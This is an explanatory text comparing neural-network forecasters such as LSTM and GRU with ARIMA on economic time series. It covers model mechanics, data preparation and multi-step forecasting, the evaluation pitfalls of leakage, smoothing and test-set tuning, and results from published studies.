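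In this example, the price has just risen from 100 to 110. Dividing the change by its typical size of 5 gives an input of 2. The memory from last month is 0.5, last month's output was 0.3, and training has produced the weights below.

| Quantity | Weighted sum | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | −0.6 × 2 + 1.0 × 0.3 + 1.0 = 0.1 | 0.525 |
| Input gate | 1.0 × 2 − 1.0 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.2 | 0.769 |
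| Candidate | 0.4 × 2 + 1.0 × 0.3 = 1.1 | 0.800 |
| Output gate | 0.5 × 2 + 1.0 × 0.3 = 1.3 | 0.786 |

The new memory is $0.525 \times 0.5 + 0.769 \times 0.800 = 0.878$, and the output is $0.786 \times \tanh(0.878) = 0.554$. If the output layer leaves this value unchanged, the forecast change is $0.554 \times 5 = 2.8$ points and the forecast price is 112.8, compared with 113 from the ARIMA model.

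The two models differ more after a large shock. If the price had risen by 50 points, the input would be 10 and the forget gate would fall to 0.009, erasing almost all of the old memory. The forecast change would be only 3.8 points, compared with 15 for ARIMA. An LSTM can therefore respond differently to small and large surprises, whereas ARIMA(0,1,1) keeps the same share of each. The LSTM's gates still depend only on the history of the series, so in the month of a shock it is no better than ARIMA at distinguishing an outlier from a level shift.

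The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler relative with two gates and no separate cell state. Its update is

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde h_t$$

where $z_t$ is the update gate and $\tilde h_t$ is the new candidate. A second gate, the reset gate, controls how much of the old state enters the candidate. The formula has the same form as simple exponential smoothing, except that the smoothing weight $z_t$ changes from month to month.

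Long memory has limited value in many forecasting problems. In *Applying LSTM to Time Series Predictable Through Time-Window Approaches*, Gers and Schmidhuber (2001) tested the LSTM on two standard series that networks with a fixed window of past values can already forecast. The LSTM had no advantage over those networks, and they suggested using it only when simpler approaches fail.

### Counting the weights

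An LSTM layer with $m$ inputs and $h$ units has four sets of weights, one for each gate and one for the candidate. The total is

$$4[h(h+m)+h]$$

*Forecasting Economic and Financial Time Series* (Siami Namin and Siami Namin, 2018) compares a four-unit LSTM with ARIMA(5,1,0), which has five autoregressive weights and an error variance. With one input, the LSTM's four units have $4 \times (4 \times 5 + 4) = 96$ weights and constants. An output layer that combines the four units into one forecast adds four weights and a constant, for a total of 101.

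The table compares several models on 120 months of data, about the length of the longest monthly series Makridakis and colleagues used. The recurrent models have one input, and all the networks have one output.

| Model | Estimated quantities | Months per quantity |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(5,1,0) | 6 | 20 |
| Simple recurrent network, 4 units | 29 | 4.1 |
| Feed-forward network, 12 inputs, 4 units | 57 | 2.1 |
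| GRU, 4 units | 77 | 1.6 |
| LSTM, 4 units | 101 | 1.2 |
| LSTM, 32 units | 4,385 | 0.03 |

The GRU count follows Dey and Salem's formula. The version in the TensorFlow software library has 12 more constants, according to *A comparative study of different machine learning methods for dissipative quantum dynamics* (2022). Longer series help only a little. The Hang Seng stock index, the shortest series in Siami Namin and Siami Namin's comparison, had 258 training months, or 2.6 per LSTM weight.

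Too many weights make even a linear model less accurate. A regression with 12 lagged changes, fitted to the 108 examples that 120 months provide, has a squared error about 13% above that of the true relationship. For a network, the number of weights overstates the problem because training may stop long before the weights have fitted every detail of the data, though someone then has to decide when to stop.

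### Preparing the data

The first step is scaling the inputs. With a weight of 0.1, index levels of 1,000 and 2,000 give sums of 100 and 200, and tanh returns 1 for both. The slope of tanh is practically zero at these values, so training cannot correct the weight. The usual remedy is to subtract the mean of the inputs and divide by their standard deviation. According to R Documentation's *Neural Network Time Series Forecasts*, the *nnetar* function does this by default. The function fits a feed-forward network to past values and is part of the same software package as Hyndman and Khandakar's automatic ARIMA.

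Taking logarithms corrects for movements that grow with the level of a series. A monthly change of 4% is 20 points when an index stands at 500 and 80 points when it stands at 2,000. Without logs, squared-error training would give months at the higher level 16 times as much influence. Zero has no logarithm, so for series that can contain zeros, such as product sales, the forecaster first adds 1 to every value. Converting a forecast back from logs tends to give the median outcome instead of the mean. The difference is negligible for the index, but for a product whose log sales have a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean is 13% above the median.

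Differencing removes the price level from the data, and window normalization has a similar effect. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, cut each series into overlapping windows of inputs and outputs and subtracted the last input month's trend value from every value in the window. If the data are in logs, a rise from 490 to 500 then gives the network the same values as a rise from 1,960 to 2,000. The forecaster adds the subtracted value back to the forecast.

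Seasonality is harder to model with a network than with ARIMA. A seasonal ARIMA model has a term at lag 12 built in, whereas a network has to learn the pattern from the data, and 120 months contain only ten Decembers. One solution is to estimate the seasonal pattern separately, remove it, train the network on what remains and add the pattern back to the forecasts. Hewamalage and colleagues did this with a decomposition method called STL, which needs at least two full years of data. The other is to choose inputs that make the pattern easier to learn. *nnetar* includes the same month of last year among its inputs, and one of the input windows in the recurrent-network study was 15 months long (1.25 seasonal periods) so that it covered a full year. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether networks need seasonally adjusted data.

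### Forecasting several months ahead

*A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues, 2011) describes three basic strategies. The iterated, or recursive, strategy trains one model to forecast the next month and uses each forecast as an input for the following one. ARIMA forecasts work in the same way. After a rise from 100 to 110, the tanh rule above gives forecasts of 112.9, 113.8 and 114.0, which level off at 114.2, close to the ARIMA forecasts.

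Iteration introduces a bias when the model is nonlinear. Suppose next month's forecast is a fall of 10 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the threshold rule above gives a rebound of 20 points after falls well beyond 20 points. Feeding −10 into the rule gives almost no rebound. But there is a 16% chance of a fall of more than 20 points, so the average rebound is about 3 points. A linear rule avoids this bias because the average of its forecasts equals its forecast for the average input.

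The direct strategy trains a separate model for each horizon, for example one that predicts the value 18 months ahead from the latest 12 months. The models don't use earlier forecasts as inputs, so forecast errors don't accumulate that way. However, the separate models may produce a jagged path, and there are fewer training examples for the long horizons. With 120 months of data and 12 inputs, the one-month model has 108 examples and the 18-month model has 91. The multiple-output strategy trains one model to produce all 18 forecasts. A network only needs a wider output layer to do this, but that increases the number of weights in the four-unit LSTM from 101 to 186.

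Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, examined the common belief that iterated forecasts have more bias and direct forecasts more variance. For a linear model with two past values and weights $b_1$ and $b_2$, the iterated two-month forecast has weights $b_1^2 + b_2$ and $b_1 b_2$. Some $b_1$ and $b_2$ can produce any pair of two-month weights, because finding them means solving a cubic equation, which always has a real solution. The best iterated and the best direct forecast are therefore equally biased. For nonlinear models, whether the biases are equal depends on the data, since applying a curve twice can produce shapes that a single model of the same size cannot. In a test with a very small network over 50 random starts, the iterated forecasts had lower average errors, but the errors varied more from one start to the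 next. In simulations, iteration did better when shocks persist in the series, and direct forecasts did better when most of the noise is measurement error.

*nnetar* forecasts iteratively by default, while Hewamalage and colleagues used multiple outputs for their recurrent networks. They based this choice on Ben Taieb and colleagues' finding that multiple outputs worked best on 111 series from a forecasting competition. Those series were daily cash withdrawals and the study did not use a neural network, so the result may not carry over to monthly economic data.

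### Stopping the training and averaging networks

As training continues, the error on the training months keeps falling, but after some point the network fits noise and its error on new months rises. Early stopping holds back some months for validation and ends training when the error on them starts to grow. The same months can also be used to choose the learning rate, the number of units and other settings. Hewamalage and colleagues tuned nine such settings. Automatic ARIMA needs no validation months because the AICc penalizes extra parameters using only the training data.

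With 120 months of data and an 18-month forecast, validation takes the most recent 18 months, which are usually the most relevant, and leaves 102 for training. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore retrained on the whole series after choosing the settings. In a volatile series, that choice may be unreliable because a few turbulent months can dominate the validation error and so determine when training stops.

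A network's forecast also depends on the random weights from which training begins, because the squared error has many local minima. *Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* describes networks that missed the global minimum, and others that fitted the training data well but forecast poorly. A common remedy is to train many networks and average their forecasts. *nnetar* trains 20 by default. In an example with monthly passenger numbers in *Neural Networks for Time Series*, the software selected a network with 16 inputs, 8 hidden units and 145 weights, and averaged the forecasts of 20 such networks.

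Averaging the forecasts of several networks can improve accuracy by more than the difference between models. Suppose the unavoidable error has a standard deviation of 5 points, and networks with different starting weights scatter around a good forecast with a standard deviation of 2. A single network then has an RMSE of $\sqrt{5^2 + 2^2} = 5.39$, which is 7.7% above the minimum. That is more than the 4.6% by which the ARIMA(1,1,0) model beat the naive forecast one month ahead. The average of 20 networks has an RMSE of 5.02, only 0.4% above the minimum, if their deviations are independent. Averaging cannot remove errors that all the networks share, such as those from a break in the series.

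More elaborate ways of combining forecasts may not help. Hewamalage and colleagues report that the forecaster Slawek Smyl tried using another network in several ways to choose or weight the forecasts of a group of recurrent networks. None worked well, but simple and weighted averages did.

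## How a comparison is run, and how faulty ones favour the network

A fair comparison of a network and ARIMA bases each forecast only on the past values of the series available when the forecast is made. Breaking this rule tends to favour the network, because it has far more weights that can fit information that should have been withheld, and more settings that a researcher can adjust until the result looks good.

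### Splitting the data by time

With a 360-month series, a researcher might fit both models to the first 300 months and score their forecasts on the last 60. Any choice that depends on forecast errors, such as the number of hidden units, must also use only the first 300 months, usually with the most recent of these set aside for validation.

In a fixed-origin test, each model forecasts once, from month 300. This gives a single error per horizon, which Hewamalage and colleagues warn in their guide to forecast evaluation may reflect whatever happened in those particular months. In a rolling-origin test, the models forecast from month 300, then from month 301 once its value is known, and so on through the test period. The same 60 test months then give 60 errors at one month ahead and 49 at twelve months ahead. Those 49 errors provide less evidence than 49 independent errors would, because twelve-month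 forecasts made in neighbouring months share eleven months of shocks and the test period contains only five separate years.

The training data can grow with each step, which suits short series, or keep a fixed length by dropping the oldest month. A fixed length can help a network when a series changes gradually, because a network trained on lagged values gives a training example from 1995 the same weight as one from 2020.

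In other fields, machine learning researchers usually prefer k-fold cross-validation. They divide the examples at random into, say, ten groups, and test on each group after training on the other nine. Every month of a short series then serves as test data. Hewamalage and colleagues cite work by Bergmeir and co-authors showing that this is valid for models that use only a fixed window of past values, if the series is stationary and the model's errors are not autocorrelated. The level of a stock index is not stationary. If the index climbs from 500 to 2,000 and the test months come from all parts of the climb, each test month has training months at a similar level before and after it. A network trained on levels then never has to forecast above its training range, which is where it would fail in use.

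### Equal terms for both models

Statistical software normally refits an ARIMA model each month, while researchers tend to train a network once and then feed it new data without retraining it. Either practice is defensible, but both models should receive each month's data as it arrives. Some comparisons have ARIMA forecast the whole test period from one origin while the network forecasts one month at a time from actual values. On a random walk with 24 test months, ARIMA's average squared error would then be 12.5 times that of one-month-ahead forecasts, and its RMSE 3.5 times. A network that copied the last month's value would appear 72% more accurate by RMSE than a perfect ARIMA model.

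The two models also need the same inputs. If the network receives interest rates and unemployment as well as past prices, a lower error may come from the extra data, so the network should be compared with a linear regression on the same data. Hewamalage and colleagues add that the models should be trained with the same objective. They describe studies that measure accuracy by absolute error but train only the proposed model to minimize it, while the competing models minimize squared error. This matters most for skewed series such as product sales, where the two objectives lead to different forecasts.

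Makridakis and colleagues found that most studies claiming better forecasts from machine learning used only one or a few series, tested short horizons, and included no simple benchmark. Leaving out the benchmark can reverse a conclusion. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, forecast the next day's close of the S&P 500 stock index from nine variables, including the last close, the unemployment rate and a measure of expected volatility. Over a test period from September 2021 to July 2025, their best linear regression had an RMSE of 54.63 index points, and their best single-layer LSTM averaged 54.06, about 1% lower. The naive forecast had an RMSE of 53.16, and none of the five linear models or 24 network designs had a lower average error.

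### Several random starts

Sitaula and Opitz trained every network design 30 times from different random weights. For the best LSTM, the RMSE had a standard deviation of 0.56 points across the 30 runs. If the results follow a bell curve, the lowest of the 30 should be about two standard deviations below the average, near 52.9, which would beat the naive forecast. Among their simple recurrent networks, the best of 180 single-layer runs had an RMSE of 52.99, although no design averaged better than 56.16. Reporting only the best run would have made the networks look successful.

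A comparison should report either the average error over the runs, with its spread, or the error of the runs' average forecast. The average forecast of ten LSTMs had an RMSE of 53.90, which was slightly better than a typical single network but worse than the naive forecast. ARIMA doesn't need repeated runs because the same data and settings give practically the same weights each time.

### Testing whether the difference is real

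Even a fair test produces a winner by chance. The Diebold–Mariano test estimates whether the gap between two sets of forecasts is larger than chance would explain. For each test month, the researcher subtracts one model's squared error from the other's, which gives a difference $d_t$. If the models are equally accurate, these differences average zero in the long run. The test divides their average by its standard error:

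$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{V/k}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of test forecasts and $V$ is the variance of the differences. For forecasts $h$ months ahead, $V$ also includes twice the autocovariances of the differences at lags up to $h-1$, because the errors overlap. A statistic above about 2 or below about −2 is significant at the 5% level.

In short test periods the original version finds differences too often. The small-sample correction that Harvey and co-authors published in 1997 multiplies the statistic by

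$$\sqrt{\frac{k+1-2h+h(h-1)/k}{k}}$$

and compares the result with Student's t distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, which has wider tails than the bell curve. With 60 forecasts, the factor is 0.99 at one month ahead and 0.81 at twelve. A twelve-month result of 2.3 therefore shrinks to 1.9 and is no longer significant.

The test has little power on a single monthly series. If a model truly explains 2% of the variance in an index's monthly changes, and those changes are normally distributed, the average difference between its squared errors and the naive forecast's one month ahead is only 7% of the standard deviation of those differences. The expected test statistic is 0.55 after 60 months and takes about 790 months, or 66 years, to reach 2. For a model that explains 10% of the variance, it takes about 152 months. A five-year test on one index can therefore rarely distinguish a useful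 model from a useless one, and an insignificant result is weak evidence that two models are equally accurate.

Daily data give more forecasts to compare, but the differences in accuracy between models are smaller. Sitaula and Opitz had 966 test days, and the ten-LSTM average was worse than the naive forecast, but not significantly (corrected statistic 1.35, p = 0.18). They conclude that the test set was too small to separate the two. *High-performance stock index trading* (2019) compared an LSTM with fitted ARIMA models on several daily indices. The LSTM was significantly more accurate at the 5% level for the S&P 500 and the Russell 2000, but not for the Dow Jones or the Nasdaq.

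Testing on many series is the practical way to gain statistical power, though series from the same economy share shocks and so provide less evidence than the same number of independent series. Researchers then often rank the methods on each series and use the Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Extra comparisons raise the risk of false findings. If ten networks are all exactly as accurate as ARIMA and each is compared with it in an independent test at the 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one test will show a significant difference. The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold for each test to 0.5%, which brings the overall risk back to about 5%.

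### A reported 84–87% cut in error

A much-cited comparison of LSTM and ARIMA on monthly economic data fails several of these requirements. Siami Namin and Siami Namin used monthly data for five stock indices and six US economic series, plus a weekly version of the Dow Jones. They trained on the first 70% of each series and tested on the last 30%, forecasting one step ahead. They used ARIMA(5,1,0) for every series and refitted it each month. The LSTM had four units and was trained once, for a single epoch, from one fixed random seed. They reported that the LSTM's error was 84–87% lower than ARIMA's on average.

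The last column of the table gives the share of ARIMA's unexplained variance that the LSTM would have to explain. It uses the ceiling formula from the first section, with ARIMA in place of the naive forecast.

| Monthly series | ARIMA RMSE | LSTM RMSE | Cut in error | Share of remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 55.3 | 7.8 | 86% | 98% |
| Nikkei 225 | 766 | 105 | 86% | 98% |
| Hang Seng | 1,307 | 142 | 89% | 99% |
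| US dollar index | 1.29 | 0.25 | 80% | 96% |
| M1 money stock | 30.2 | 3.2 | 90% | 99% |
| Transportation prices | 2.67 | 0.57 | 79% | 95% |
| Housing prices | 0.52 | 0.43 | 18% | 32% |
| Food and beverage prices | 0.48 | 0.40 | 17% | 31% |
| Medical care prices | 0.81 | 0.80 | 1% | 2% |

The headline percentages come from averaging RMSEs in different units. M1, measured in billions of dollars, accounts for 84% of the total ARIMA error across the six economic series, so the 84% reduction for that group mostly reflects M1. The unweighted average of the six individual reductions is 47%.

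The S&P 500 figures are not credible as a forecast from past prices. The test period covers about the last 20 years of the data, when the index averaged a little under 1,400. A typical monthly change of 4% was therefore about 55 points, so ARIMA's RMSE of 55.3 is close to what the naive forecast would give. The fixed order did ARIMA little harm here, since fitting five unnecessary weights to 568 months raises the RMSE by less than half a percent. The LSTM's RMSE was a seventh of ARIMA's, so the network would have to explain 98% of the variation in monthly returns. Economists still dispute whether any of that variation is reliably predictable.

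The gains are also largest where a better model should help least. They are 84–89% on stock indices, whose past values are least useful for predicting the next change, and 1–18% on the price indices for medical care, housing and food, which move much more steadily.

The algorithm that Siami Namin and Siami Namin printed may explain the error reduction. In its testing loop, the network's input and the correct answer are both the value at position *i* of the test data. A network that receives the month it is supposed to forecast only has to reproduce its input. But the listing cannot be the whole program. Read literally, it also sets every training target to zero, and the authors say they left out parts such as the data transformation to keep it simple. In the code they ran, each position may have held a pair of months, one for the input and one for the answer. The code they ran and the source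 of the error reduction are therefore unknown. A naive benchmark would have exposed such a problem at once, but the study has none.

They also varied the number of epochs from 1 to 100 and found no consistent effect on accuracy. That is plausible for a series whose past contains no usable pattern, but the network's error should then be near the naive forecast's.

### Windows and scaling

Leakage occurs when information from the test period reaches a model before the model makes its forecast. It usually happens while the researcher prepares the data, for example by cutting the series into windows and then dividing the windows into training and test sets. With 12 input months, month 310 is the target of one window and an input to the next twelve. If the researcher divides the windows at random, month 310 can be a test target while the network trains on windows that contain it. Dividing them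 in time order does little harm, because the first test windows only reuse the last training months as inputs, and a real forecaster would know those months too.

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect with an LSTM on 1,462 daily temperatures, building the windows either before or after dividing the data. In 10-fold cross-validation with a ten-day window, building the windows first gave an RMSE of 2.30 degrees instead of 2.89 at three days ahead, understating the error by 20.5%. At one day ahead, the understatement was 3.7%. With a single split by time it stayed below 5%, and in one case the leaky version had the higher error. Some of the gap may have another cause, because building the windows afterwards drops examples that cross a boundary, so the two versions train and test on slightly different data. The sizes may also differ for economic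 data.

Scaling can also leak information from the test period, as when a researcher scales prices to between −1 and 1 with the minimum and maximum of the whole series. If prices run from 80 to 120 in training and reach 200 in the test period, all the training prices are scaled to below −0.33. The later prices then stay within the range where the network's units respond, whereas a forecaster with only the training data would have scaled 200 to 5. The correct procedure is to compute the scaling from the training months and apply it unchanged to the rest. The mistake matters less for monthly changes, because adding 60 months to 300 usually shifts their average and spread little.

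A model can also be given data that had not been published at the time of the forecast. The US unemployment rate for March comes out in early April. Sitaula and Opitz aligned monthly series with daily prices by carrying each value forward within its reporting period, which could give a model the March figure during March. If so, the leak favoured their regressions and networks, which still did worse than the naive forecast.

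### Smoothing and decomposition hybrids

Smoothing the whole series before the split can reveal the exact value to be forecast. In a three-month centred average, the smoothed value for February is the mean of January, February and March. If the index was 1,980 in January and 2,000 in February, and the smoothed February value is 2,020, then March must be $3 \times 2{,}020 - 1{,}980 - 2{,}000 = 2{,}080$. A network given both the original and smoothed series can learn this calculation from the training data.

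Some studies also score their forecasts against the smoothed series, which makes even a pure random walk look predictable. If the index's monthly steps have a standard deviation of 80 points, no forecast based on its past values can have an expected RMSE below 80. Monthly changes in its three-month average have a standard deviation of only 46 points. Successive changes in the average share two of their three steps, so a regression on the previous change explains 44% of the variance and reduces the RMSE to 34. This is 57% below the minimum for the index itself, but the reduction comes entirely from the smoothing.

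Sitaula and Opitz found this practice in research on stock forecasting that uses wavelets, a technique for separating slow movements from fast ones. They estimate that smoothing the test values lowers the reported RMSE by 10 to 20 points on daily S&P 500 data. Smoothing the test values and reporting only the best run can together reduce a properly measured error of about 55 points to about 34, and without a naive benchmark readers cannot tell that the figure is too low. They consider it legitimate to smooth only the training targets, as long as the forecasts are scored against actual prices.

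Decomposition hybrids split a series into several components, from rapid fluctuations to a slow trend, forecast each with its own model, and add up the forecasts. Common methods for splitting the series are empirical mode decomposition and the empirical wavelet transform. The slow components are smooth and easy to forecast, which makes the results look impressive. But in the middle of a series, each component's value depends on months both before and after it. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) lists 15 published studies that decomposed all the data before separating training from test months. It also cites earlier work showing that a single new observation noticeably alters the existing components. Nikseresht (2025), in *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning*, proves that applying the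 empirical wavelet transform to the full sample leaks future information.

The remedy is to recompute the decomposition at every forecast origin, using only the months known by then. *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021) describes three ways to do this. A forecaster can decompose only the data inside each input window, decompose the whole history up to the origin and keep the latest values, or extend the series with a simple model's forecasts before decomposing it, so that the decomposition has values on both sides of the latest month.

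Decomposition loses much of its appeal when it uses only the data available at the forecast date. The end of a series has no later months to draw on, so the components are least reliable for the months from which the forecast starts. A network trained on components from the middle of the series therefore receives different inputs when it is used to forecast. Safari, Price and Chung (2020), in *Analysis of Empirical Mode Decomposition-based Load and Renewable Time Series Forecasting*, examined this boundary effect on electricity data and warn that ignoring it can lead to poor forecasts in real-time use. The components are also calculated from the same past months that ARIMA receives, so they add no information and the limit on improvement still applies, but they may make an existing pattern easier for a network to learn.

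A hybrid of this kind prompted Makridakis and colleagues to begin their large comparison. In 2017 the journal *Neural Networks* published an article by Wang and Wang that combined a network with empirical mode decomposition to forecast stock prices. Makridakis and colleagues thought the reported accuracy was extremely high for series that are close to random walks. They asked the corresponding author for the information they needed to replicate the results and got no answer. The editor-in-chief suggested they contact the other author, who did not reply either. This episode therefore doesn't show whether the decomposition leaked or whether the results were right. Makridakis and colleagues concluded that journals should require benchmarks and published data.

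### Plots that trail the actual line

Many papers support their claims with a chart in which the forecasts closely follow the actual series. On a one-month-ahead chart, the naive forecast does too, because it is the actual series shifted one month to the right. Over 30 years, that shift is 1/360 of the chart's width and hardly visible. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that the eye judges the horizontal distance between the two lines, while the forecast error is the vertical distance. If an index falls from 2,000 to 1,800 in a month, the naive forecast misses by 200 points, but its line shows the same fall one month later, right beside the actual one.

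Correlation between forecast and actual levels has the same weakness. In Sitaula and Opitz's test, the naive forecast had a correlation of 0.9973 with the actual close, slightly higher than that of any network. A more useful chart plots forecast changes against actual changes. On this chart the naive forecast is a horizontal line at zero, and a model with no skill produces a cloud of points with no pattern.

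### Weak ARIMA settings and tuning on the test set

Researchers often spend far more time on their network than on the model they compare it with. A fixed ARIMA(5,1,0) loses little accuracy on a random walk but can do badly on a seasonal series, because it has no term at lag 12. If a toy maker's sales triple every December, the model will miss the jump each year, while a network with 12 past months as inputs can learn it. The network's advantage then comes from knowing last December's sales, which a seasonal ARIMA model or the seasonal naive forecast would also use. Hewamalage and colleagues report that papers at leading conferences, including some prize winners, have compared new methods with non-seasonal benchmarks on seasonal data. A study should at least choose its ARIMA model by automatic order selection with seasonal terms.

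Tuning on the test set is harder to detect because the published method can look correct. Sitaula and Opitz tried three optimizers (the rules for updating the weights), three learning rates and three batch sizes, or 27 combinations for each design, and chose among them using validation data. Suppose a researcher instead picks the combination with the lowest test error. If all 27 are equally good and their test errors vary independently with a standard deviation of 1%, the best will look about 2% better than it is. For an index, a real improvement of that size would require explaining 4% of the variance in monthly changes.

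Makridakis and colleagues' own study has a fault of this kind. They tried ten ways of preparing the data, including logarithms, seasonal adjustment and differencing, and compared a feed-forward network's errors on the 18 test months of each series. Its average sMAPE ranged from 8.0% to 11.9%, depending on the preparation. They then used the version with the lowest MASE for all their networks. This should have favoured the networks, but ARIMA was still more accurate.

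## Networks trained on one series at a time

A single-series network has to learn every weight from the history of the series it forecasts, which for monthly data is a few hundred observations at most. Early studies disagreed on whether these networks beat ARIMA. In larger tests in 2011 and 2018, simple statistical methods were usually more accurate.

### Early studies on one or two series

Boyd, Kermanshahi and colleagues (1996) made one of the first comparisons on monthly economic data in *A comparison of artificial neural network and time series models for forecasting*. They forecast US live cattle and wheat prices and found the network considerably more accurate than ARIMA. In 2001, Alon, Qi and Sadowski studied total US retail sales from 1978 to 1985, when recessions and recoveries made sales volatile, and during the calmer period from 1986 to May 1995. They concluded that a feed-forward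 network forecast better than ARIMA, Winters exponential smoothing and linear regression.

Cracan (2020), in *Retail sales forecasting using LSTM and ARIMA-LSTM*, reran the comparison and confirmed only half of it. Each test covered the last 12 months of a period and measured the average absolute error as a percentage of actual sales (MAPE). In the volatile period the network's error averaged 1.7%, against 2.2% for ARIMA. In the calm period ARIMA averaged 1.8% and the network 2.9%. With data from 1967 to 2018 the network did worse still, at 4.0% against 1.8% for ARIMA. Its inputs were a trend and 11 indicators for the month of the year. They did not include past sales, so the network could only extend a curve fitted to past data. It also had 113 weights but only 84 months of training data in the first period.

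Chu and Zhang (2003), in *A comparative study of linear and nonlinear models for aggregate retail sales*, showed with the same kind of data that twelve test months are very few. They forecast each year from 1995 to 1999 using the previous ten years, and rebuilt every model each time. They trained one version of the network on the raw data and another on data seasonally adjusted with the US Census Bureau's program. The regression used only a trend and month indicators.

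| Test year | ARIMA | Network, raw data | Network, adjusted data | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 1996 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| 1997 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 1998 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 14.0 |
| Average | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.5 |

The figures are RMSEs in billions of dollars. The best model depended on the test year, with ARIMA having the lowest RMSE in 1996 and the regression in 1998. Over the five years, the network on adjusted data had an RMSE 17% below ARIMA's, but more than half of that gap comes from 1999, when sales grew unusually fast. The network on raw data only tied with ARIMA. Chu and Zhang did not try ARIMA on the adjusted data, so part of the gain may come from the adjustment program.

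Other studies conflict in the same way. *Choosing Forecasting Model for Livestock Products Prices* (2013) covered beef, sheep meat, milk and wool, and found ARIMA better for nominal prices but a network better for the same prices adjusted for inflation. In *An investigation and comparison of artificial neural network and time series models* (2007), Zou, Xia and colleagues forecast Chinese wheat prices. A weighted combination of ARIMA and a network had the lowest errors, but the network alone was best for detecting turning points and for trading profit.

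The largest gains tend to come from studies that chose the network after trying many. Aryal and Wang (2003), in *Neural Network Forecasting of the Production Level of Chinese Construction Industry*, kept the ten best networks, picked the one with the lowest RMSE, and reported an error 49% below ARIMA's. By the ceiling formula, that network, which had one input and 31 hidden units, explained 74% of the variance ARIMA had left over. If the RMSE was measured on the test months, picking the network this way lowered the reported error.

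Makridakis and colleagues cite a 1998 review by Adya and Collopy of 48 network studies, which found mixed results. Even studies with dozens of series had conflicting results. Chu and Zhang describe a 1992 study of 88 seasonal series from the first Makridakis forecasting competition, which found that networks can learn seasonality unaided, and a 1999 study of 68 series from the same collection, which found the opposite.

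### The test on 1,045 monthly series

Makridakis and colleagues ran a larger comparison than these, using 1,045 M3 series. For each series, they trained a separate model with each method on all but the last 18 months. The eight statistical methods included automatic ARIMA, ETS and Theta. The ten machine learning methods included a feed-forward network, a Bayesian version that starts from assumptions about which weights are plausible, a simple recurrent network and an LSTM.

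The first test used forecasts one month ahead. The fit column shows each model's mean squared error on the training months, as a percentage of the squared average level of the series.

| Method | sMAPE (%) | MASE | Fit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 7.12 | 0.47 | 2.30 |
| ARIMA | 7.19 | 0.47 | 2.59 |
| Theta | 7.23 | 0.48 | 2.36 |
| Bayesian network | 8.17 | 0.53 | 2.11 |
| Feed-forward network | 8.39 | 0.55 | 2.11 |
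| Naive 2 | 8.58 | 0.56 | 3.66 |
| Recurrent network | 9.48 | 0.54 | 1.98 |
| LSTM | 11.67 | 0.72 | 1.84 |

The feed-forward network was barely better than Naive 2, the seasonally adjusted naive forecast, and the LSTM was much worse. The recurrent network did worse than Naive 2 on sMAPE but slightly better on MASE. An earlier study of the same series by Ahmed and co-authors had reported an error of 8.34% for a feed-forward network, and other researchers got a similar result with their own software. The error for the radial basis function network, however, fell from 15.79% in the earlier study to 9.57%.

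Only the feed-forward and Bayesian networks went on to the second test, where they forecast all 18 months from the end of the training data. The table shows average sMAPE.

| Method | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 8.96 | 10.53 | 13.19 | 10.89 |
| ARIMA | 8.93 | 11.08 | 13.84 | 11.28 |
| Bayesian network, iterated | 9.39 | 12.08 | 14.80 | 12.09 |
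| Feed-forward, iterated | 9.53 | 12.34 | 15.00 | 12.29 |
| Feed-forward, 18 separate networks | 9.53 | 12.69 | 16.08 | 12.77 |
| Naive 2 | 10.78 | 12.46 | 15.08 | 12.77 |
| Feed-forward, 18 outputs | 10.72 | 13.55 | 16.20 | 13.49 |

The iterated Bayesian network compares slightly better on MASE, where it scored 0.93, ahead of Holt's method at 0.94 and simple exponential smoothing at 0.97 but behind ARIMA at 0.89.

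The more elaborate methods of forecasting several months were less accurate. A network with five inputs and 11 hidden units, the largest the researchers allowed, has 78 weights with one output and 282 with 18 outputs. A 63-month series provides 58 training examples for the one-output network and 41 for the 18-output network.

Preparing the data changed the feed-forward network's accuracy more than most choices of method did. On raw data, its one-month sMAPE was 9.15%. Removing the seasonal pattern lowered this to 8.16%, and also stabilizing the variance lowered it to 7.96%, the best of the ten variants. Removing only the trend raised the error to 10.43% with a fitted straight line and 11.87% with differencing. ARIMA scored 7.34% with no preparation.

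Seasonal adjustment helped so much partly because these networks had at most five past months as inputs, which excluded the same month a year earlier. In *A Comparative Study of Autoregressive Neural Network Hybrids*, Taskaya-Temizel and Casey tried 256 network designs on nine monthly US series and found far larger errors with fewer than 12 inputs. The best designs had 12 to 32 inputs, mostly with only two hidden units, and learned the seasonal pattern from unadjusted data. The number of inputs may therefore account for some of the old disagreement about seasonality. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey also found that differencing worked better than a fitted line for removing trends on eight of the nine series, the reverse of the M3 result, so neither method is a safe default.

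### Why the better fit gave the worse forecast

The LSTM's squared error on the training months was 29% lower than ARIMA's, but its sMAPE on new months was 62% higher. The radial basis function network had the best fit of all, at 1.66%, but a larger forecast error than Naive 2. Makridakis and colleagues attribute this pattern to overfitting, in which a model fits noise. ARIMA guards against overfitting by penalizing extra parameters, while the feed-forward network trained for up to 500 iterations, which was too many for some series and too few for others.

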